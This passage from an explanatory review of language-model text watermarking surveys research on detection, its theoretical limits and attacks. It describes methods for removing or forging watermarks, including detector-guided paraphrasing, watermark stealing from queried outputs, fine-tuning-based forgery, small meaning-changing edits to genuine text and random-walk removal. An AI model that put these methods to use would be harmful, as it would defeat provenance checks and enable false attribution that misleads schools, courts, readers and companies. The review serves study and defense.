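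The mean score gives these empty layers as much weight as the informative ones. Once C has reached 1, adding layers leaves the total surplus unchanged and spreads it over more values. As the number of layers m grows, the surplus in the mean shrinks as 1/m, but the chance variation shrinks only as 1/√m. The z-score therefore falls as 1/√m, so quadrupling the layers halves it. Pasting a marked passage into a longer human text dilutes the signal in the same way.

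Omidi and colleagues tested this on 100-token texts from Gemma-7B, at a false positive rate of 1%. The detection rate rose from 4% with one layer to 88% with 28, then fell to 1% with 100, no better than chance. Dilution alone doesn't explain such a steep drop, because if z-scores are high enough to detect 88% of texts at 28 layers, about 30% should still be detectable at 100. The 88% peak may not be typical, since Nemecek and colleagues, who also used the mean score, detected only 39% of texts of 200 tokens.

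A detector can avoid the dilution by giving deeper layers less weight. SynthID-Text's Bayesian score is trained on examples to estimate how informative each layer is. With this score, the detection rate rose with the number of layers and then levelled off. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a simpler option, a mean that gives each successive layer less weight. But in the experiments in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025), weighting made little difference, especially at high temperatures, possibly because the higher entropy means deeper layers still provide evidence.

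Omidi and colleagues also designed a "layer inflation attack". For each new token, the attacker sends the same text to the watermarked model 2^N times and puts the returned tokens through N further knockout rounds, in which the token that appeared less often wins. With N = 10, the detection rate on previously detected texts fell to 13–16% for three models. The mean score dropped from 0.548 to 0.494, below the threshold of 0.510.

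Extra layers can't fully account for this result, because empty layers pull the average toward 0.5 but not below it. The attack favours tokens that the watermarked model rarely returns, which tend to be the ones the key disfavours. It therefore removes the signal from the text itself, so the Bayesian score's tolerance of extra layers may not help.

The attack also takes a lot of requests, 1,024 per token, and preferring rare words should make the text less fluent. It only works if repeated requests return different tokens. If the requests all share one key, a deep tournament almost always picks the same token.

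### Choosing among drafts

An adversary who can query a detector can generate several versions of a text and keep one that passes. Suppose their z-scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the detector flags any version that scores above 4. The chance of success then depends mainly on the average score.

| Average z | One version passes | At least one of ten passes | Versions needed for even odds |
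|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 82% | 4 |
| 6 | 2.3% | 21% | 30 |
| 7 | 0.13% | 1.3% | 500 |
| 8 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 22,000 |

Selecting among sampled outputs defeats a weak signal but hardly affects a strong one. The z-score grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text only 2.6 times as long raises the average z-score from 5 to 8.

A yes-or-no verdict is enough for this kind of selection. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the verdict helps an attacker, using 1,000 answers of about 360 tokens from Qwen2.5-7B and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Ordinary paraphrasing removed the Gumbel-max watermark from 70.4% of texts. When the attacker could try paraphrases at increasing temperatures and stop at the first one that passed, the rate rose to 81.4%. With small edits to at most 10% of the words, the verdict raised success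 only from 1.5% to 1.6%. Both results fit the table, because selection helps when an attack already comes close to the threshold.

With a numerical score, an attacker can select piece by piece, which is far more powerful than selecting among whole texts. Suppose a text has an average z-score of 8, with the signal spread equally over 20 sentences. An attacker who generates ten versions of the whole text has a 0.03% chance of success. Generating ten versions of each sentence and keeping the lowest-scoring one takes the same amount of text, but it lowers each sentence's score by about 1.54 of its own standard deviations. Over 20 sentences, this lowers the average z-score of the whole text by 1.54 × √20, or 6.9, from 8 to about 1.1. A verdict alone would not allow this, because a single sentence is too short for the detector to flag.

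In Milis and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who could see every token's score removed the Gumbel-max watermark from 99.9% of texts by steering the paraphrase. With the same access, editing 10% of the words removed it from 72.2% of texts, but removed a green-list watermark from only 15.9%. This is probably because Gumbel-max scores are very uneven. Even in unmarked text, the top tenth of tokens contributes a third of the total score, whereas all green tokens count equally.

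Even if the detector hides its token scores, an attacker can estimate them when it reports a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. The attacker adds or removes a token and sees how the p-value changes.

### Guidance from a different detector

An attacker doesn't always need scores from the detector that will check the text. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan et al., 2025) used one detector to guide a paraphrase and tested the result on others. The paraphraser, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, generates up to 50 candidates for each next token. The guiding detector scores the text so far with each candidate added, and the software keeps the candidate whose score is most human-like. The attack requires no training, though a developer could also train a model on such scores.

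The table gives the share of AI-generated texts that each of eight detectors caught at a false positive rate of 1%. OpenAI's RoBERTa-Large, a trained classifier, guided the adversarial paraphrases. The "zero-shot" detectors are not trained on labelled examples and use the probabilities that a language model assigns to the text.

| Detector | Type | No attack | Plain paraphrase | Adversarial paraphrase |
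|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | Trained | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa-Base | Trained | 18.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| MAGE | Trained | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| RADAR | Trained | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| GLTR | Zero-shot | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Green list | Watermark | 100% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Unigram | Watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% |

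On average, the attack cut the detection rate by 88% relative to its original value, compared with 30% for plain paraphrasing. With three other detectors as guides, the reduction was 81% to 87%. But five of the eight detectors detected less than a third of the texts before the attack, so some of these large relative reductions started from a low rate.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the attack transfers because good detectors all learn roughly the same picture of human writing, so they classify the same text as human. This makes sense for the unkeyed detectors, but a watermark detector doesn't measure how human a text looks, and the guiding detector has no access to the key. Guidance probably weakens the watermark by leading the paraphraser further from the original wording. Three rounds of plain paraphrasing had almost the same effect on the green list, leaving 15.5% detected, but were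 less effective against Unigram, leaving 42.4% detected.

The attack reduced text quality only modestly, according to GPT-4o's ratings. Plain paraphrases averaged 4.75 out of 5, adversarial ones 4.48, and texts put through three rounds of plain paraphrasing 4.26. Across all guiding detectors, 87% of adversarial paraphrases received a 4 or 5. The attack also made paraphrases less predictable, bringing them closer to human writing. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, was 9.3 for plain paraphrases, 14.3 for adversarial ones, and 15.0 on average for human texts.

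Keeping a detector private therefore helps more if it detects a watermark than if it uses no key. To evade a private detector that uses no key, an attacker can download a trained classifier and query it thousands of times per text. Text that evades the downloaded classifier will probably evade the private one too. But no substitute for a watermark detector can identify which tokens carry the watermark without the key.

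### Public and private detectors

*Mark My Words* recommended in 2023 that a watermark detector return only a verdict, limit the number of queries and watch for clusters of similar queries. According to the European Commission, the EU's code of practice requires providers to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens but lets them restrict access to the detector to verified expert users. The code's stated reason is that text watermarks are less reliable.

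Nemecek and colleagues argue for more openness. Unless the detector reports scores, outsiders can't measure how well a deployed watermark survives editing, or how often the detector flags human writing that a model has only lightly corrected. People whose work a detector wrongly flags can contest the result only through the company that produced it. One option they raise is to give scores only to accredited parties.

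In experiments by Milis and colleagues, access to the detector's verdict made watermark removal somewhat easier, but plain paraphrasing already worked well without it. Access to token scores also made forgery practical, letting attackers pass off up to 79% of human-written answers as watermarked, compared with about 1% when they saw only a verdict.

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the software picks one of two keys at random for each token, and the company publishes a detector for only one of them. An attacker who uses the public detector mostly changes the public half of the signal. The company can then test the combined score and also look for a suspicious gap between the two halves.

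This works less well against an adaptive adversary, who knows about the second test and stops before the gap becomes too large. With the public half's token scores, such an attacker got forgeries past both tests for up to 45% of texts. Paraphrases steered by those scores removed the watermark from up to 99% of texts, compared with 81% for paraphrasing without a detector. When the public detector returned only a verdict, it added little risk of removal beyond what was possible without one. Publishing the token scores is therefore still dangerous, even with the second key.

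## How are watermarks learned and forged?

A green-list watermark makes some tokens more frequent than they would otherwise be, so an attacker who can query the model can steal the watermark without the key or the detector. They collect watermarked and ordinary text, compare how often each token follows the same preceding tokens, and treat those that are more common in the watermarked text as probably green. They can then forge the watermark by favouring these tokens or remove it by avoiding them.

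### Estimating the favoured tokens

A model without a watermark might continue "The weather was cold and" with "grey" 30% of the time. With a watermark that uses h = 1, γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, that share rises to about 55% if "grey" is green after "and" and falls to about 14% if it is red, assuming that a quarter of the remaining probability lies on green tokens. In 50 such sentences, the attacker would see "grey" about 27 times if it is green or 7 times if it is red, instead of 15.

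In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues counted pairs of common words in this way and then forged a text by hand. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) automated the attack in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*. They collected 30,000 responses from a watermarked model, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. For comparison, they used text from a different open model, since an attacker usually can't switch the watermark off. They scored each token by dividing its frequency in watermarked text by its frequency in ordinary text after the same context. The score is half this ratio, capped at 1, or 0 if the ratio is below 1. If "grey" is green, its ratio is about 1.8 and its score is about 0.9.

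The attack's main target was SelfHash, a green-list variant that uses three preceding tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, while 30,000 responses of up to 800 tokens contain at most 24 million tokens, so most contexts never appear in the sample. But SelfHash determines the list from only one token, whichever of the three preceding tokens and the candidate token has the lowest hash value. The attack estimates which preceding token that is and pools all the contexts that contain it. Without pooling, the success rate fell from around 80% to below 50%.

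To forge a text, the attacker runs their own model and raises each token's logit in proportion to its score. The forgery can succeed even if the estimate is wrong about many tokens. With γ = 0.25, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% flags a 450-token text once about 31% of its tokens are green instead of the usual 25%.

Jovanović and colleagues counted a forgery as successful if a detector with that false positive rate flagged it as watermarked and GPT-4 graded it at least 6.5 out of 10. When Mistral-7B wrote the forgeries, 80% to 86% succeeded. The rate was just as high for harmful requests, including ones that the watermarked model, Llama-2-13B, always refused. A forger could therefore make a company appear responsible for text that its model would not write. With the paraphraser DIPPER, the attack also succeeded at least 74% of the time in adding the watermark to existing texts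 while preserving their meaning.

The same estimate also helps remove watermarks from long texts. In texts of about 1,000 tokens, DIPPER alone removed the SelfHash watermark from at most 3%, but it removed the watermark from between 76% and 90% when it also avoided the tokens that were probably green. MarkSec found that stolen rules added little to paraphrasing, but it tested much shorter texts, where paraphrasing alone often removes enough of the signal.

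A larger h makes the rules harder to learn but paraphrasing more damaging to the watermark, so designers had expected a trade-off. Jovanović and colleagues found that a small h doesn't ensure that the watermark is robust to removal, because an attacker who has learned the rules can also use them to remove it.

Later studies have had mixed success with the original attack. In MarkSec, Li and colleagues used it to forge 100 texts in each of four green-list settings, and the detector accepted at most 1%. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported success rates of 6% to 19% at a false positive rate of 1%. Their shorter texts and use of only 10,000 samples may explain part of the difference from the original results, but MarkSec's near-zero rate remains unexplained.

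A newer attack by Zhang and colleagues builds eight estimates, each based on a different selection of the three preceding tokens, and chooses among them at every step. This raised the success rate to between 36% and 48%, and the attack needed only 2,000 samples to match the original attack's results with 10,000. When the green list depended on the token four places back, which the attack does not use, the attack did little better than chance.

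De-Mark, an attack by Chen and colleagues, sends the model targeted queries and can use the token probabilities that some APIs return. In MarkSec, the detector accepted 98% to 100% of De-Mark's forgeries, but only 47% to 64% were both accepted and graded at least 3 out of 5 for quality.

### Stealing from SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text is much harder to forge with this method. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) ran the 2024 attack on their own watermarked copy of Llama-2-7B. To find out why it mostly failed, they started with a green-list scheme and added SynthID-Text's features one by one.

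| Watermark | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|
| Green list with h = 3 | 82% |
| Green list with h = 4 | 15% |
| With the knockout tournament added | 9% |
| With repeated contexts left unmarked, as in SynthID-Text | 4% |

The longer context spreads the attacker's evidence over more cases. The tournament probably interferes with the attack because it boosts tokens by varying amounts, whereas the attack assumes that all green tokens get the same boost. Skipping repeated contexts leaves less of the watermark in the text that the attacker collects.

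With 90,000 queries instead of 30,000, the success rate rose to 15%. These queries would cost about $126 at the original study's prices, so cost is a weak obstacle, although a provider might notice the traffic. Using SynthID-Text's Bayesian score brought the rate back down to 5%. The score is trained on watermarked text from the model and unwatermarked text from people, so it partly responds to the model's own style, which a forger using another model doesn't reproduce. Zhang and colleagues' newer attack also had limited success, with 4% to 13% of its forgeries passing at a false positive rate of 1%.

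SynthID-Text's resistance to forgery comes with weaker resistance to removal. DIPPER removed the watermark from more than 90% of the 1,000-token texts without stolen information, and from nearly all of them with it.

### Training on watermarked text

A model trained on watermarked text picks up the watermark's statistical biases, an effect researchers call radioactivity. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that this effect can be detectable even if only a small fraction of the training data is watermarked. A company that watermarks its model's outputs could use it to find out whether a competitor has trained a model on them, a practice known as distillation.

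*DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses radioactivity to forge watermarks. The attacker first fine-tunes a small open model on about 10,000 watermarked responses and compares its logits with those of the original model. Averaging the differences over many contexts cancels most of what the model learned about the subject matter and leaves the watermark's bias toward certain tokens, both overall and after particular preceding tokens. The attacker then adds a multiple of these averages to the original model's logits as it generates text.

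They tested the attack on a green-list watermark in Llama 3.1 8B, with a 3-billion-parameter model as the forger. At a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector accepted 51% of the forged book reports, 65% of the genuine ones, and 19% of those from a model that had only been through the fine-tuning. An and colleagues also ran De-Mark without access to token probabilities. The detector still accepted 70% to 90% of its forgeries, so hiding the probabilities provides little protection.

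DITTO's results on SynthID-Text depend heavily on the prompts. About 80% of its forgeries passed as watermarked in creative writing, but no more than 8% did in book reports. In creative writing, the detectors also flagged up to 10% of unmarked text, although their nominal false positive rate was 0.1%. Fewer than 80% of those forgeries would therefore pass a properly calibrated detector.

A developer can also strip an inherited watermark. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan et al., ACL 2025) studies how. According to An and colleagues' summary, the developer can largely erase the signal by paraphrasing the training texts or by counteracting the trained model's learned preferences as it generates text. DITTO takes its method of extracting the watermark from this paper, but strengthens the signal instead of cancelling it.

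The absence of an inherited watermark is therefore weak evidence that a developer did not copy a model. An inherited watermark doesn't prove copying either, because the developer may have unknowingly trained on marked text from the web.

*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong et al., 2026) trains a paraphraser on only 100 pairs of texts, each an unmarked text and a watermarked paraphrase of it. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns from a numerical reward. A reference model computes the probability of each token twice, once given the unmarked text and once given the watermarked version. The paraphraser gets a reward for tokens that are more likely given the watermarked version, with more weight on positions where several wordings are plausible. A second reward encourages it to preserve the meaning.

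The attack's advantage over earlier methods was largest against PF, a watermark that acts on the sampling step. A 4-billion-parameter model produced texts that passed the detector and kept their meaning in 62% of cases. The same model reached only 6% after ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 examples.

The attack may not learn the watermark's rules in any detail. The 100 watermarked texts contain only about 50,000 tokens, roughly one for every entry in a typical vocabulary. Against PF, the attack succeeded 21% of the time with 50 pairs, 61% with 100 and 25% with 200, which suggests that training is unstable. A paraphraser trained on SWEET, a green-list variant, also passed PF's detector 47% of the time. If the two watermarks had unrelated keys, learning one should not help with the other, so the attack may partly exploit quirks of the detectors.

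Huang and colleagues also retested DITTO on EWD, another green-list variant, and counted how many forgeries kept the original meaning. The next table combines their results for the 4-billion-parameter model with MarkSec's.

| Attack and watermark | Accepted by the detector | Accepted and usable |
|---|---|---|
| De-Mark on the green list (Li and colleagues) | 98–100% | 47–64% |
| DITTO on EWD (Huang and colleagues) | 94% | 56% |
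| RLSpoofer on EWD (Huang and colleagues) | 87% | 57% |
| RLSpoofer on PF (Huang and colleagues) | 83% | 62% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on EWD (Huang and colleagues) | 63% | 51% |

"Usable" text has a high enough quality grade in MarkSec and is similar enough in meaning in the other rows. Ordinary fine-tuning looks far weaker than DITTO when judged by acceptance alone, but the difference is small when the text must also keep its meaning.

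### Small edits to genuine text

The easiest forgery, which researchers call piggyback spoofing, alters a text that the watermarked model wrote, so the attacker doesn't need to learn anything about the watermark. Suppose a 200-token answer with a z-score of 8.2 states that a drug is safe for children. Inserting "not" before "safe" reverses the meaning and lowers the z-score to about 8.1. The detector still attributes the text to the model, which did write nearly every word, although the claim is now the attacker's.

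Robustness against paraphrasing makes this attack easier. With Unigram's fixed green list, an attacker could replace half of the 200 tokens and still have a z-score of about 4. A designer would want this if the replacements were synonyms, but the detector only counts green tokens, so its score doesn't distinguish a harmless correction from a new accusation or a changed dose.

A watermark can also be too fragile to be useful. If any edit made the watermark undetectable, nobody could add a false claim to a marked text and have the whole text attributed to the model, but correcting a typo would also remove the evidence that the model wrote it. Unforgeability in this strict sense conflicts with robustness. To allow some edits and reject others, a detector has to account for how they change the meaning.

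*DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tries to build such a judgement into the watermark. A small neural network processes the recent text and produces two sets of token preferences, standard and adversarial. Training makes the two sets agree on benign text and differ on malicious text. As the model writes, the software uses the standard set for benign passages and the adversarial set for malicious ones. The detector runs the same network on the finished text, and a large difference between the two sets indicates malicious content.

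The detector can then estimate where that content came from. If the model wrote it, the words should match the adversarial preferences active at the time. If someone inserted it into a benign answer, the words should match those preferences less often.

In the experiments, GPT-4.1 added harmful content to watermarked texts. The ordinary green-list score did no better than chance at identifying the altered texts, with an average AUC of 0.50, while DualGuard averaged 0.93. At a false positive rate of 5%, DualGuard detected 26% to 78% of them, depending on the model and the type of text. It was less accurate at determining whether the model or an editor had written the harmful content, with an average AUC of 0.87, and it detected 38% to 52% of the altered texts at the same false positive rate. These detection rates are too low, and the false positive rate too high, to settle individual disputes.

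DualGuard also depends on what its network has learned to treat as malicious. An edit that changes a dose or reverses a statement about a company's profits could cause more harm than an insult, but it may not resemble the toxic text used in the tests.

### Signatures, traces and verifiable detection

Cryptography offers stronger protection against forgers who imitate the watermark. In an asymmetric scheme, a private key inserts the watermark and a separate public key detects it. The watermark can carry a digital signature, which nobody can feasibly produce for new text without the private key, however many marked texts they have collected. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that such schemes often need hundreds of tokens to hold the signature, so they cannot watermark many short answers.

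A signature doesn't resolve the conflict with robustness. Even a harmless change to the words it covers invalidates it. If it covers only part of a text, an attacker can leave that part alone and change the rest.

Learned forgeries can also be detectable. Someone who has estimated the watermark's rules from samples knows them best after common phrases and hardly at all after rare ones, whereas the real key works equally well after both. Favoured tokens in a forged text therefore tend to cluster after common phrases. Gloaguen and colleagues developed tests for such traces in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2025).

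In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 attempted forgeries of SynthID-Text. Its false positive rate matched the theoretical value. It reliably detected forgery when it had enough text, so it is better suited to a campaign of forged articles than to a single short message. It doesn't help against piggyback spoofing, because the watermark in those texts is genuine.

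VOW deals with mistrust of the company that operates the detector. A company might deny that its model wrote an embarrassing text, and a customer might not want to upload confidential documents to find out. Before using a watermark, the company publishes a signed record that fixes the detection rule and commits it to one secret key. A check then works as follows:

1. The customer's software splits the text into tokens, each paired with its preceding tokens.
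2. It encrypts the pairs in a way that still lets the company apply the key to them, and sends them to the company.
3. The company returns the results with a proof that it used the key from the published record.
4. The customer's software verifies the proof, decodes which tokens are green and runs the statistical test itself.

The company learns how many pairs the text contains but not what they are. It can refuse to answer, but it can't return a false result without failing the verification. The customer can later show the text and the record of the exchange to a third party, who can confirm the result without the company's help. In Luan and colleagues' tests, VOW detected 99.4% of watermarked texts of 200 tokens and flagged 6 out of a million unwatermarked ones.

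This protocol proves that the test was run honestly, but not that the model wrote the text. It also tells the customer the colour of every token, which is what a forger wants to know. Using detector feedback, Luan and colleagues built texts that passed all three green-list detectors they tried. They conclude that a positive result is evidence of a text's origin only if the key has stayed within the declared system and nobody has used detector feedback to assemble the text.

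### Verdicts that accuse and verdicts that clear

A watermark's false positive rate applies to text whose author had no information about the key, so it doesn't limit how often a forger succeeds. A stricter threshold also offers little protection against forgery. For the 450-token text with γ = 0.25, cutting the false positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 raises the required share of green tokens from about 31% to 34%. This eliminates 99% of the false positives that would occur by chance, but a forger can meet the new threshold by favouring green tokens slightly more.

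How much forgery matters depends on who benefits from a positive verdict. When a school checks essays for chatbot text, a positive verdict hurts the student, so the most likely attack is scrubbing the watermark. Forgery would have to come from someone who wants to harm the student or the company behind the chatbot. Some watermarks encode a customer's identity, and a forged one could incriminate that customer. The accused may have drafts or server logs to rebut the verdict, and a cautious school or court would ask for such evidence before acting.

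With other monitors, a positive result clears the party being monitored. A reader might trust medical advice because it carries the watermark of a reputable company's model, or a customer might accept a service because its outputs match the expected statistics of the advertised model. The monitored party therefore has a reason to forge a positive result. It may be able to collect thousands of genuine samples, train a model on them and test that model in private before anyone checks. A successful forgery looks like an ordinary pass, so the people relying on the result have no obvious reason to object.

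## What are the theoretical limits of detection and of evasion?

The experiments so far tested particular detectors against particular attacks, and a better detector or a better attack could change the results. Theorists have tried to establish what even the best possible detector can't do, and whether any watermark could withstand every attack. Their theorems depend on assumptions about writers, models and attackers, and researchers have since tested some of these assumptions.

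### How overlap limits a detector

Some texts could come from either a person or a language model. If the whole text is "Thank you for your email", no detector can tell who wrote it. The more human and model writing overlap, the more mistakes even the best possible detector makes.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two sources of text differ. Each source has some probability of producing a text in a given set, and TV is the largest difference between the two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if every text is as likely to come from one source as from the other, and 1 if no text could come from both.

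Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used TV to limit what any detector can achieve. At a fixed threshold, a detector flags a certain set of texts. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the model's text falls in this set, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that a person's text does. By the definition of TV, the two can't differ by more than TV:

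TPR ≤ FPR + TV.

If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2 and the false positive rate is 1%, a detector can catch at most 21% of the model's texts. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it (AUROC, called AUC in earlier sections) is here the probability that a random text from the model scores higher than a random text from a person.

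The inequality determines the highest possible ROC curve. This curve starts at a height of TV, where the false positive rate is 0, and rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, where the false positive rate is 1 − TV. The area above it is a right triangle whose two shorter sides both have length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle from the whole square gives

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

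When the total variation distance (TV) between two sources of text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Sadasivan and colleagues show that a detector can reach this limit exactly for some pairs of sources, though for many pairs even the best detector falls short.

Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that if human and AI texts are equally common, the best detector has an average error rate of ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two text distributions. At TV = 0.2, it is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

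### How far apart people and models are

Nobody can measure the total variation distance between human and AI writing directly, because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated it by sorting the vocabulary into five groups and replacing each token with its group's label. By this estimate, text from larger versions of GPT-2 was closer to the web text used to train them. They infer that detection will get harder as models improve.

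This evidence is weak for current chatbots. Merging tokens into five groups hides most differences in wording, so the true distance could be much larger than the estimate. Companies also train chatbots to answer in a particular style, which may make their output less like ordinary human writing. But the inequality holds for any two sources, and someone could train a model to imitate a specific group of people.

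Human writing also has no single distribution, as Schnell points out. A detector for general use has to separate AI text from the writing of novelists, schoolchildren and scientists working in a second language, and it performs worst on whichever group writes most like a model. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell describes, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. After ChatGPT had enriched the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI editing made the essays look more human to the detectors.

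The inequality explains why adjusting the threshold can't solve this problem. If a model writes very much like one group of people, any detector must either flag many of those people or miss most of the model's texts. Detection can be easier on a narrower task. Schnell also cites a study of essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Detectors built for that test separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, and the study found no evidence that they disadvantaged non-native speakers.

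The overlap between human and model text doesn't limit a watermark detector. For someone who has the key, the total variation distance between marked and human text can be close to 1, even if the two look the same to everyone else.

### Many texts from one source

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that a detector often has more than one text to work with, such as all the posts from a social media account. Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both human and AI texts, but AI texts score 0.3 higher on average. For a single text, the AUROC is only about 0.58. The mean score of 100 independent texts has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the same difference is three standard deviations and the AUROC is about 0.98.

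According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of texts needed for detection grows as 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance, so halving the distance quadruples the number of texts. This holds for a slight shift that affects every text, but detecting a rare giveaway takes fewer texts. If one response in 100 contains a sentence that no person would write, TV may be as low as 0.01, but 300 responses have a 95% chance of including at least one such sentence.

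Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers. Sadasivan and colleagues ask what happens as two sources become more similar, and Chakraborty and colleagues ask how much evidence a detector needs to tell them apart while some difference remains.

The reply's experiments support its general point better than its exact numbers. A simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.73 with one text and 0.97 with two. In the bell-curve example, a second independent text would raise 0.73 only to about 0.81, so something besides the extra text probably contributed. Chakraborty and colleagues also estimated the AUROC of the best possible detector that compares word sequences, which rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six. But they had only 500 passages from each source. Most six-word sequences would appear just once in a sample that small, so even two samples from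 the same source would look different.

More text helps detection much less if the texts aren't independent. One person's writing has lasting habits, and so do the outputs of an AI account that always uses the same prompt. Suppose these differences between sources account for a tenth of the variance in scores. Averaging many texts from one source removes the other nine tenths but leaves that tenth.

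| Texts from one source | AUROC if independent | AUROC with lasting differences | Caught at 1% FPR if independent | Caught at 1% FPR with lasting differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 8% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 75% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 100% | 8% |

With 1,000 texts, the detector can estimate the source's average score very precisely. But many people have the same average as a typical AI account, so only a detector that measures something else about the texts could distinguish the two.

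Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent texts by dividing the sample into groups that are independent of one another. The number of texts needed for detection rises with the dependence inside each group. This helps with a document on many unrelated topics, but a single author's habits affect everything they write, so all of it belongs to one group.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that large samples are often unavailable. A teacher can't ask a student for many essays to run through a detector, and a person may write some of a bot's posts. A large sample also helps less when the detector doesn't know which texts belong together. A school might have 100 essays from 100 students, ten of whom used AI. In the bell-curve example, this raises the average of all 100 by 0.03, or 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which is no easier to notice than a single AI essay. Even a clear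 result for the whole group would not identify the ten students.

A customer testing a deployed model is in a better position, because they can send the same prompt thousands of times and know that every answer came from one service. The calculation still assumes that the service handles all these requests the same way.

### A random walk away from any watermark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. They prove that, under certain assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible, even if the key and the detector are secret.

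Their attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the text. A student who wants to hide a watermark in an essay needs any unmarked essay that would get the same grade. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker starts with the marked text and makes a small random change, for instance by deleting a few words and having a small language model fill the gap.
2. A judge, which can be another language model, rates how well the new text answers the original prompt.
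3. If the rating is at least as high as that of the marked text, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise they discard it and try another.
4. The attacker repeats this many times.

This process is a random walk through the set of acceptable texts. After enough steps, the text no longer depends on the marked text where the walk began, just as the order of a well-shuffled deck no longer depends on its starting order. The changes and the judge's ratings don't depend on the key either, so the final text is independent of the key, and the detector flags it at no more than its false positive rate.

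The proof requires the walk to mix, which means that the probability of reaching any given text eventually stops depending on the starting text. The attacker must be able to get from any acceptable text to any other through a chain of small changes, without passing through an unacceptable one. The walk must also not move in a fixed cycle. The number of steps it needs to mix is called the mixing time, and the attack is practical only if the mixing time is manageable. If only some of the proposed changes preserve quality, the attacker needs proportionally more attempts.

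Under these assumptions, the attack succeeds with a probability of about (1 − FPR)/2, or 45% for a detector with a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%. The probability is halved because Zhang and colleagues assume only that the walk mixes among texts of at least median quality, so the guarantee covers only watermarked texts that start in the better half. If the walk also mixes at lower quality levels, the success rate approaches 1 − FPR, the most that any attacker without the key can expect.

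Zhang and colleagues argue that if a text can vary enough to carry a watermark, it can usually vary enough for the attack to work. Neither is possible when there is only one acceptable answer, such as the correct solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. They also expect better models to favour the attacker. In a thought experiment, the attacker adds to the prompt an arbitrary condition that only one acceptable answer satisfies. A sufficiently capable model would have to give that answer, leaving no choice for the watermark to influence. For a long text, however, finding that answer could take an astronomical number of attempts, unless the condition is simple enough for the model to follow as it writes.

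In a test on 200-token continuations that Llama-2-7B wrote for news articles, the random walk lowered the average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list watermark and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram. The small model T5 proposed the changes, and a model trained on human preferences did most of the judging. GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, compared the results with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. The average scores for the two schemes were −0.08 to −0.09, a slight preference for the originals, but they include only texts from which the attack had removed the watermark.

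T5 could not have written the articles itself. When T5 tried, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version in all 40 comparisons. The attack therefore let a weak model remove the watermark while keeping most of the quality of the stronger model's text, and it relied heavily on the judge to do so.

### Testing the assumptions

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such walks mix and whether automated judges are good enough. The study took watermarked texts from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, and changed them in seven ways, from replacing single words to rewriting the whole document.

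The test of mixing took two different answers to the same prompt and ran the walk from one of them. A language model then judged which of the two the resulting text came from. If the walk had erased all trace of its starting point, the model would have been right only half the time. Llama 3.1 70B identified the origin in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and more capable models identified it in the rest, even though the walks had run for up to 1,000 steps when changing single words and 100 to 250 steps when changing longer passages.

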